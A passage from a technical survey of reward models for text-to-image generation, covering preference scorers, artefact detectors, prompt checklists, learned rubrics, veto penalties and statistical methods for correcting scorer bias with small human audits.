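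On this account, the problem grows as generators improve. When generators often left out the moccasins, penalising a mismatch was usually right. Now that most images contain both the cat and the moccasins, people choose between them on light, texture and setting, which the formula counts as mismatch. The paper predicts that such scorers will help early versions of Stable Diffusion but push newer ones towards sparse images.

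The evidence for this is mixed. The formula is an analogy, and it fits ImageReward less well because ImageReward does not compute a cosine. Scores also fell most for the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by 0.27 on ImageReward and 0.29 on PickScore, although the formula would put that generator in the range where scores are still rising. A more likely cause is that it follows long prompts poorly and leaves out requested content, in which case the lower scores were justified. For the other five generators, scores fell by at most 0.08 on ImageReward and 0.12 on PickScore, which means the plain image is predicted to win at most 53% of the time.

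People did not judge these pairs either. The richer images count as better because of how the researchers made them and because an aesthetic predictor scored them highly. PickScore usually ranked the richer image first on the paper's test set, but in that set the richer image also came from a newer generator than the plain one. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore, its images gained detail, but their colours and styles were distorted.

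*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* provides the best support, by testing a remedy with people. It introduces one scorer that stops penalising an image once it contains what the prompt asks for, and another that rates the picture without using the prompt. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator trained on the product of the two scores to the original in 67.3% of comparisons, and to the one trained on PickScore in 71.4%. But simply rewarding detail would be a mistake, because about a third of the user prompts that Ban and colleagues classified ruled out unrequested additions.

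### Detectors for malformed objects

If scorers trained on overall preference share a blind spot, another scorer of the same type may well have it too. A scorer with a narrower job has a better chance of covering it. ArtifactReward is simply a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question. The model answers whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

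$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues tuned the question given to the model without retraining the model itself. They started from a one-line question and about 200 labelled images. A program repeatedly collected the images that the model got wrong, had a language model suggest why, rewrote the question and kept the best versions. One final version asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate surrealism. The 80% in the table would be too high if any test images were also used for tuning.

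Training the larger Janus-Pro on HPSv2 alone lowered GPT-4o's realism grade from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. Adding ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetics grade from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. Realism improved when ArtifactReward was added to each of the other rewards too. These grades come from an AI model, so it is unclear how much of the difference people would notice.

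*PortraitGen* (2026) takes the same approach for pictures of people. It argues that existing scorers are not sensitive enough to the artefacts in generated portraits and adds two scorers built for them.

### Questions about the prompt

A checklist like the one in *Arena-T2I Hard* includes questions such as "Is there a cat?", "Is it wearing moccasins?" and "Are they red?". Ban and colleagues make some questions depend on others, so if there are no moccasins, the answer to the colour question is automatically "no". Otherwise an image with a red rug might get credit for red moccasins. The generator trained without this rule won only 45.8% of comparisons with the version trained with it.

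Vision-language models answer questions about images fairly reliably. Two of them matched a human annotator on 93.0% and 91.9% of 1,810 questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3% agreement with the majority of three people on 365 questions. But on 117 questions that require specific evidence from the image, a model agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly, without a step to ground its answer in that evidence. *UniGenBench++* (2025) examined 168 disagreements between Gemini and human annotators and attributed 53% of them to compositions and relations between objects. PickScore and ImageReward also do badly on spatial relations, so question-based checks may share some of their weakness.

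These checks also go out of date. *GenEval* (2023) introduced an object-detector check that agreed with annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between two annotators. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that had failed the GenEval check, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. That audit covered only failures, so it does not give the check's overall error rate, but it suggests that most of a good modern generator's remaining "failures" can be mistakes by the check.

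None of the three questions about the cat concerns its legs, because a checklist covers only what is in the prompt, and people rarely specify that a cat should have four legs.

### Rules learned from human choices

Written rules, or *rubrics*, can cover things that the prompt leaves unsaid. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, extract them from just 256 pairs of images with known human choices. A vision-language model explains why people might have preferred one image and turns the explanation into general rules. A second model then estimates the probability $P_j(x,y)$ that image $y$ satisfies rule $j$ for prompt $x$, and the score is a weighted sum:

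$$s(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\,P_j(x,y)$$

A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human choices and drops rules that don't improve the fit. The procedure then finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, prompts the model to identify what the rules are missing, and adds new rules.

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 62.5% with these rules and 59.4% when it compared the two images directly. The rules helped a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, much less (71.4% with them and 70.8% without). Kao and colleagues also trained generators on several rewards and asked 30 people to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. The participants chose the image from the generator trained on the learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

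### Preference, rubrics and a veto

The October 2026 paper by Ban and colleagues is the most thorough test of such combinations with human voters. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a strong open generator, on a preference score, a checklist of requested content and a second checklist that penalises additions that the prompt rules out.

They then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring flaws. It added garbled text that nobody had asked for, and it tended towards photographs when the prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each flaw. The text detector examines a single image, while the style detector compares the image with the original generator's output for the same prompt.

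The detectors act as a veto. If $z$ is the standardised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a violation and 0 otherwise, the score used in training is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If an image has garbled text, the veto lowers a preference score of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. Images without the flaw get no bonus, so the generator cannot earn extra reward just by passing the detector. With the veto, the trained generator won 63.5% of comparisons with the original, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the team instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward as an ordinary score, it won 52.6%.

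In Arena's human votes, the original FLUX.2-dev had a rating of 1,133, and training without the veto raised it to 1,190. The final version, made by averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the veto, reached 1,202. With that 69-point lead, it is predicted to win 60% of votes against the original. Training a second generator, Ideogram 4, without a veto raised its rating from 1,204 to 1,224.

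Most of the improvement therefore came before the veto. The last 12 points are within the margin of error of about 13 points, and when judged by Gemini, the generator trained with the veto did no better than the one trained without it (63.5% against 64.2%). Averaging the two generators raised the win rate to 66.0%, but averaging any two separately trained generators might have helped. The control averaged two checkpoints from a single run, so it did not test this. The team also used only one random seed.

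The case for the checklists is much stronger. Generators trained on preference alone won at most 50.7% of comparisons with the original when the team used its own scorer, and 46.1% with PickScore. They also got worse at following prompts as training went on. With the two checklists added, the win rates were 64.2% and 58.1%.

### Flaws nobody has noticed yet

One objection to adding scorers is that each covers only flaws that someone has already noticed. Ban and colleagues had to train a generator, look through its failures and identify two tricks before they could write a detector for either. They also found that training could badly damage Ideogram 4's ability to render text, so they added a reward for text rendering. With further training, a generator may shift to a flaw that no detector covers, and its scores will look just as good as before.

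A scorer does not always need a list of flaws. *AutoRubric-T2I* derives its rules from image pairs that the existing rules get wrong, so a rule can cover a flaw that people voted against, even if no researcher has described it yet. Using these pairs instead of random ones brought a modest gain of 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the scorer alongside the generator to tell generated images from reference images. The scorer can then penalize any difference between the two, even one that no one has named. The paper reports a 93.5% win rate over a generator trained on PickScore. But such a scorer learns what the reference images look like, which is not necessarily what people want for a given prompt. It would also miss any flaw that appears in the references too.

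These methods weaken the objection but don't remove it, because they all depend on new evidence from outside the scorers. Human choices can expose an unnamed flaw only if one image in a pair has it and the other doesn't. If every cat in the images has five legs, no vote between two of them will produce a rule about legs. Researchers also tend to send people the pairs on which the scorers disagree. A flaw that both scorers miss can just as easily appear in images they both rate highly, so people need to inspect some of those too.

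## Using a small set of human judgements to correct and test the scorers

A *human audit sample* is a small set of images that people judge and the models also score. Researchers need this outside evidence to work out how accurate the two scorers are and to detect errors they share. If researchers draw the sample at random, they can also use it to correct a result based on thousands of images that only the models have scored.

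### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people prefer a newly trained generator to the original. Each generator makes one image for each of 10,000 prompts, and PickScore ranks the new generator's image higher for 58% of them. That figure includes any bias PickScore has towards either generator. Human votes on 300 random pairs would avoid this bias but would have a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

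Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of evidence:

1. Score all the pairs.
2. Have people judge a random subset.
3. Calculate the scorer's average error on that subset.
4. Subtract this error from the scorer's average over all the pairs.

If people choose the new generator's image in 52% of the 300 audited pairs and PickScore chooses it in 59%, PickScore's average error is seven points. Subtracting this from the uncorrected win rate of 58% gives a corrected win rate of 51%.

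Let $h$ be 1 if a person chooses the new generator's image and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the scorer's pick in the same form. With $N$ scored pairs, of which people judge $n$, the estimate and its approximate variance are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - h_j), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{s-h}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_s}{N}$$

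The second term of the variance is tiny when $N$ is large, so precision depends mostly on how much the scorer's error varies from pair to pair.

This estimate stays valid even if the scorer is poor, because the method measures the scorer's error without assuming anything about it. For example, if people penalize five-legged cats and PickScore doesn't, the average error includes that difference. A poor scorer only widens the margin of error. For the estimate to be valid, however, the audited pairs must be a random sample and the scorer must not have been trained on the audit's votes.

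Subtracting the whole error can waste the scorer's information, though. If its picks have the same variance as the votes and a correlation of 0.5 with them, then $\sigma^2_{s-h} = \sigma^2_h$, and the result is no more precise than the votes alone. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, avoid this with *control variates*, an older statistical technique that gives the scorer a weight $\lambda$:

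$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{audit}}), \qquad \lambda = r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between scores and votes. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the estimate is $52 + 0.5 \times (58 - 59) = 51.5\%$. According to PickScore, the audited prompts suited the new generator slightly better than the full set did, so the estimate drops by half a point. A useless scorer gets a weight near zero, which leaves the plain human average. With the best weight and a large $N$, the variance is approximately

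$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) \approx \frac{\sigma_h^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

### What a second scorer is worth

With several scorers, each gets its own weight, and $R^2$, the share of the variance in human judgements that the best weighted sum explains, replaces $r^2$. The audit is then as precise as a larger number of human judgements without scorers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-R^2}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{r_A^2 + r_B^2 - 2\,r_A r_B\,\rho_{AB}}{1-\rho_{AB}^2}$$

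Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scorers' correlations with human judgements, and $\rho_{AB}$ is their correlation with each other. If $r_A = r_B = r$, this simplifies to $R^2 = 2r^2/(1+\rho_{AB})$. The table shows what 300 human judgements are worth when each scorer's correlation with them is 0.5.

| Scorers | $R^2$ | Equivalent human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 |
| One | 0.25 | 400 |
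| Two, correlated 0.9 with each other | 0.26 | about 410 |
| Two, correlated 0.49 | 0.34 | about 450 |
| Two, correlated 0.3 | 0.38 | about 490 |
| Two with independent errors (correlated 0.25) | 0.40 | 500 |

A nearly redundant second scorer adds fewer than ten judgements, while one with independent errors adds 100. The 0.49 row uses the correlation between PickScore and ImageReward implied by the best-of-64 experiment.

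The second scorer can help even if it predicts preference poorly. Suppose scorer B mostly measures colour saturation, which A overrates and people hardly care about. If B has a correlation of 0.1 with human judgements and 0.6 with A, the formula gives about 436 judgements, compared with 400 for A alone. B gets a negative weight, so it cancels part of A's error. B would add nothing only if $r_B$ equalled $\rho_{AB}\,r_A$, which is 0.3 here.

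A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic for many current comparisons. If the human votes and the scorer's picks both split evenly between the generators, a scorer with pairwise accuracy $a$ has a correlation of $2a-1$ with the votes, so a correlation of 0.5 requires 75% accuracy. With PickScore's 79.8% accuracy on HPDv2, 300 judgements would be as informative as 465 without a scorer. With its accuracy of about 57% on the difficult pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, they would be only as informative as about 306. Using the sizes of the score differences as well as the picks may help somewhat.

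### Limits on the savings

Scoring more images reduces the number of human judgements needed only up to a fixed limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for one yes-or-no scorer and a random audit. No unbiased method can make the human judgements worth more than $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many judgements used without a scorer, where $r$ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human ones. The proof covers only methods that ignore the content of each prompt and use just the scores and judgements. When two systems are evenly matched, the scorer would have to agree with people on about 85% of pairs to double the value of their judgements.

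They also prove that no amount of scoring can more than double the audit's value when the scorer agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds and both rates are at least 50%. This limit applies, for example, if a generator wins 75% of its contests and a scorer is right about 70% of them. The theorem does not cover close contests, where any useful scorer's accuracy exceeds the generator's win rate. It also leaves open the possibility of larger gains when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Sampling some kinds of prompt more heavily might help a little too.

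Disagreement between people sets another limit. If $r$ is now the scorer's correlation with the average opinion of many people, and $\gamma$ is the variance between people judging the same item divided by the variance of that average opinion across items, Chaganty and colleagues' formula for the gain is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-r^2+\gamma}$$

Even a perfect scorer, with $r=1$, gains only a factor of $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$. For evenly split votes, this cap depends only on how often two people agree. ImageReward's annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, so a perfect predictor of their average opinion would make 300 single votes as informative as about 430. The 490 in the table is therefore unattainable with annotators who agree at that rate. With the 78.1% agreement found on HPDv2, the cap would be about 685.

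In tests, automatic scorers have only modestly reduced the number of human judgements needed. Chaganty and colleagues needed 7–13% fewer when they used word-overlap and sentence-similarity measures to help evaluate summaries and answers to questions. In *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024), adding language models' judgements of chatbot answers to human votes made the estimates as precise as 20–35% more votes would have. The gain was about 50% for classifiers of real photographs, but that experiment estimated the classifiers' accuracy, not which images people liked.

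Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, come closest to testing whether a second scorer helps. They used 250 human labels and the verdicts of two Gemini models to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot to another. Among the standard methods, using the cheaper Gemini model alone was best with a small budget, and using both was better with a large one. Their own method, which divides the budget between scorers according to cost, did better still, but PickScore and ImageReward take so little compute that both can be run on every image.

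None of these experiments measured preferences between generated images. The figures for PickScore and ImageReward are therefore calculations, and a pilot should estimate the correlations before a study is planned around them. The number of judgements needed will probably stay in the same range. For an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer a generator 55% of the time, a researcher needs about 784 votes without scorers, 588 with one scorer from the table and 482 with two that have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for such calculations.

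### Which pairs to audit

If people judge only the pairs on which the scorers disagree, the audit will miss every pair that both scorers get wrong. In the earlier example, where the scorers have accuracies of 70% and 65% and an error covariance of 0.10, they disagree on 24% of pairs and are both wrong on 20.5%.

Some of the audited pairs must therefore come at random from those on which the scorers agree. Suppose the researcher audits 150 pairs of each kind, with these results:

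| | All pairs | Audited | Pairs each audited pair represents | PickScore right | ImageReward right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers agree | 7,600 | 150 | 50.7 | 109 | 109 |
| Scorers disagree | 2,400 | 150 | 16 | 91 | 59 |

Pooling the 300 pairs without weighting would give accuracies of 67% for PickScore and 56% for ImageReward. These figures are too low because disputed pairs make up half of the audit but only 24% of the whole set. Weighting each pair by the number of pairs it represents in the whole set gives 70% and 65%.

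The audit also measures how often both scorers are wrong together, which the agreement rate could not show. People rejected the scorers' shared choice in 41 of the 150 agreed pairs. This implies that both scorers are wrong on about 21% of all pairs, with a margin of error of five points. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 11%, so the scorers clearly share errors.

The same weighting corrects a generator's win rate. If pair $j$ has a probability $\pi_j$ of entering the audit, the estimate is

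$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar s_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{audit}} \frac{h_j - \lambda s_j}{\pi_j}$$

Every pair needs some chance of being selected for human judgement. If $\pi_j$ is zero for all pairs on which the scorers agree, no weighting can make up for the missing human judgements. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their standard method loses its guarantees when the judged items are not a uniform random sample, and they provide versions that correct for known differences between the judged items and the rest.

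The best share of disputed pairs in the audit depends on its purpose. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) collects more human labels where the scorers leave more uncertainty. In this example, the scorers are right on only 73% of the pairs they agree on, so those pairs are nearly as uncertain as the disputed ones. The most precise estimate of PickScore's accuracy therefore comes from an audit with about 26% disputed pairs, barely more than their share of the whole set. If the scorers were right on 95% of the agreed pairs, the best share would be about 41%. Someone who mainly wants examples of errors to study can reasonably include a larger share of disputed pairs than the most precise estimate calls for.

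Even a random audit is bad at finding rare flaws. If one image in 1,000 has a particular flaw, 300 random images have only a 26% chance of including it. If none of the 300 has the flaw, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1% of images.

### When to repeat the audit

A correction measured on one generator may be wrong for another. Dorner and colleagues demonstrate this on a multiple-choice test, using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, as the answer key. They graded Claude Sonnet and improved versions of it that they simulated by replacing some of its wrong answers with right ones. The key badly distorted the ranking, because a model loses a point for being right where the key is wrong. A scorer could similarly penalise a new generator for improvements that were absent from the scorer's training images. The researcher therefore needs a new audit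 for each new generator, including a substantially retrained one.

New prompts also require a new audit, especially if they involve something the scorers handle badly, such as spatial relations. Stronger selection pressure requires one as well. In the earlier best-of-64 example, an audit of ordinary images would have found no average error to correct, although error made up half of the winning images' gain in score. People need to judge images selected in the same way as those in the final result, or generated by a model trained in the same way.

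Old audits can still be used to set the weight $\lambda$. The estimate is unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, so a researcher can take $\lambda$ from last month's audit and remeasure only the average error. Cowen-Breen and colleagues likewise allow correlations from an earlier labelled dataset, and a wrong value makes the estimate less precise but not biased. Simply adding the old votes to the new ones would be a mistake. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that naive pooling makes the results invalid, and develops methods that learn from related tasks while keeping each result valid.

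A repeat audit can be smaller than the first if it only needs to catch a large change. With 100 votes and no scorers, the margin of error for the new win rate is about ten points, so a shift of three or four points would go unnoticed.

### How the human study affects the correction

The method treats people's votes as the truth, so careless or badly instructed judges will produce a wrong correction. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, 17 of which had no human evaluation. Of the other 20, only four stated how many people rated each image, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

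Their own experiments on a crowdsourcing site show how much the choice of raters matters. Three people rated the realism of each of 200 images from one to five, half of them photographs and half from Stable Diffusion. Raters screened only for age, willingness to see offensive content and experience on the site gave the generated images an average of 3.81, while raters with the site's "Masters" status gave them 2.65. The first group gave the photographs 4.78 and the Masters gave them 4.58, so the gap between real and generated images was twice as large among the Masters. The Masters also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.53 rather than 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. The less selected group worked about twice as fast, which suggests that many of them weren't looking carefully.

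The wording of the question also had a large effect. When Otani and colleagues replaced general labels with specific descriptions, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its caption. Better agreement also makes the scorers more useful, because less of the variation in the votes is noise. Chaganty and colleagues reduced $\gamma$ from 1.00 to 0.36 by having people edit a summary until it was good instead of rating its overall quality. They point out that changing the question also changes what the study measures. For example, a correction from judges who followed ImageReward's manual would not apply to what app users freely choose.

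It is usually best to spread a fixed number of votes over many prompts. With four generators of clearly different quality, Otani and colleagues needed more than 100 prompts for a consistent ranking, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend more than 500. One vote on each of 300 pairs gives a more precise win rate than three votes on each of 100, because it averages over differences between prompts as well as between people. Repeated votes are still necessary to judge a particular pair or to separate the scorers' shared errors from human disagreement, so an audit might sensibly collect extra votes on a random part of the sample.

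Both generators should also receive the same prompts. In tests on machine translation, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of the corrected comparison by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset. The paper also found that the usual significance test can report too many false differences when the human sample is small, and it offers a permutation test as a safer alternative. Relying on a language-model judge with no human sample was far worse, as the judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

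An audit can be inexpensive. Otani and colleagues paid five cents per rating and collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours. At those rates, 300 judgements would cost $15, before the site's fees, and take under an hour. In the table, a good second scorer is worth 90 extra judgements, which would cost $4.50. For a single comparison with crowdworkers, it is easier to buy the extra judgements than to use a second scorer. The savings matter more when the judges are trained annotators or when a team has to audit dozens of generators.
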